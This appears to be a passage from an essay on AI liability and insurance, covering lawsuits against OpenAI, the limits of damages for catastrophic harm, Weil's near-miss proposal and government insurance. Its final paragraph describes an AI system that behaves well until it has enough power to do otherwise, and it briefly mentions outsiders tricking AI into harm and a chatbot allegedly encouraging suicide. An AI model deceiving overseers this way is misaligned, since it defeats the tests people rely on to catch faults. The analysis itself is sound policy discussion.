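Insurance works by pooling losses that happen independently, so it is also vulnerable to common-cause failure. AI creates this risk because thousands of an insurer's customers may use the same model. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times in 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused 10,000 losses at once.

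### Courts

Courts act after the harm, but the prospect of paying damages can make a company careful beforehand. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press, their central allegation is that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints include allegations that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". It also faces more than a dozen private suits.

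Florida sued about three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, and a judgment may take years more. That delay is tolerable for harms that courts can compensate and companies can correct. A lawsuit also requires the victim to find the right defendant. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* asks who should pay if an outsider tricks an AI system into causing losses to a third party, since the user and the victim may both have been unable to foresee it. Harm that crosses borders, the subject of *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), also raises the question of which country's courts can act.

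### When the harm is larger than the company

Courts cannot collect more in damages than a company and its insurers are able to pay. Suppose a firm worth $500 billion faces a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion in harm, a little less than the world economy produces in a year. The expected harm is $1 trillion. But the firm can lose only its $500 billion, so it expects to pay at most 1% of that, or $5 billion. The table shows what happens to this firm as the possible harm grows and the chance stays at 1%.

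| Harm if it happens | Expected harm | Most the firm expects to pay | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million | 100% |
| $500 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | 100% |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $5 billion | 5% |
| $100 trillion | $1 trillion | $5 billion | 0.5% |

Suppose a safeguard costing $20 billion would halve the risk of the $100 trillion harm. It would be worth $500 billion to the public but would save the firm at most $2.5 billion in expected damages. A firm that counted only damages would therefore not buy it, even if no rival were pressing it to release sooner. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the firm would pay nothing, because no court would be left to award damages.

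Asbestos shows, on a smaller scale than an AI catastrophe, that a company can cause more harm than it can pay for. The manufacturer Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982, facing thousands of lawsuits from people who had fallen ill decades after breathing in the fibres. The trust set up to compensate them ran short of money and for many years paid only 5% to 10% of the value of each claim. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a similar limit, writing that a company might be so large that its eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation, because "it might take down civilization with it". Their remedy is to prevent such concentrations of power.

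### Making companies pay for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed in 2024 that courts should make AI companies pay for catastrophic risk while they still can. When an AI system caused a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's losses. It would base them on the larger risk the company had taken, even if nobody had acted maliciously or recklessly. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, so a developer that could not find an insurer could not release its system.

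Suppose the firm in the example has a 50% chance of a near miss before any catastrophe. To charge it for the full $1 trillion of expected harm, a court would have to award $2 trillion. The firm could pay at most $500 billion, so its expected payment would be $250 billion. That is 50 times what it would expect to pay under ordinary damages, but only a quarter of the expected harm. The proposal works better for smaller risks. If the chance of the $100 trillion harm were one in 10,000 and the chance of a near miss were 10%, an award of $100 billion, which the firm could pay, would cover the expected harm.

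*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) raises several objections to punitive awards for near misses. The awards would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, so a near miss that cost its victims $10 million might justify less than $100 million. Courts and juries would also have to estimate how closely a small accident was related to a catastrophe that had not happened. A developer might learn little from the award about which safeguards it should have used.

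Compulsory insurance has a different limit: no commercial insurer can cover an existential risk, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out. American property and casualty insurers have a combined financial cushion of roughly $1 trillion, about a hundredth of the harm in the example.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* therefore proposes that the government insure developers against the largest losses and charge each one according to its risk. Nuclear power is a partial precedent, and *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) examines its lessons for AI. In 1957 private insurers would insure each American nuclear plant for at most $60 million, so Congress promised another $500 million and limited the operators' liability.

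A government insurer could charge a firm before any accident, which is an advantage over the courts. A fair premium for the firm in the example would be $1 trillion, more than the firm is worth, so charging it would amount to a ban. But officials would need to know the probability of catastrophe, and Carlsmith's reviewers gave estimates from 0.00002% to more than 77%. For a harm of $100 trillion, those estimates imply premiums from $20 million to more than $77 trillion.

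### Small failures have to come first

Customers, most insurers and courts learn from failures that have already happened. They can prevent a catastrophe only if smaller failures with the same cause come first, somebody traces them to that cause, and the company fixes it in time. Self-driving cars meet these conditions well, because they drive millions of miles, most of their accidents are small, and investigators can examine each one.

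Suppose there is a 1% chance that a widely used AI system has a fault that would eventually cause a catastrophe. Suppose also that the fault causes small failures 100 times as often as catastrophes, and that both happen at random. The chance that a catastrophe comes before the first small failure is then 1/101. If the first small failure always led to an immediate and complete repair, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 1% to about 0.01%, the ceiling often attributed to LeCun. If people traced only one small failure in ten to its cause, the chance that a catastrophe comes before the first traced failure would be 1/11, and the risk would fall only to about 0.09%. Slow or partial repairs, like OpenAI's repair of its package service in July, would leave the risk higher still.

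The calculation fails for a system that behaves well until it has enough power to do otherwise, because it might cause no small failures. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They expect developers to look for it during development and throughout deployment, with help from AI. If they are right, the developers' tests would provide the protection, since customers, insurers and courts would have nothing to react to before the catastrophe.
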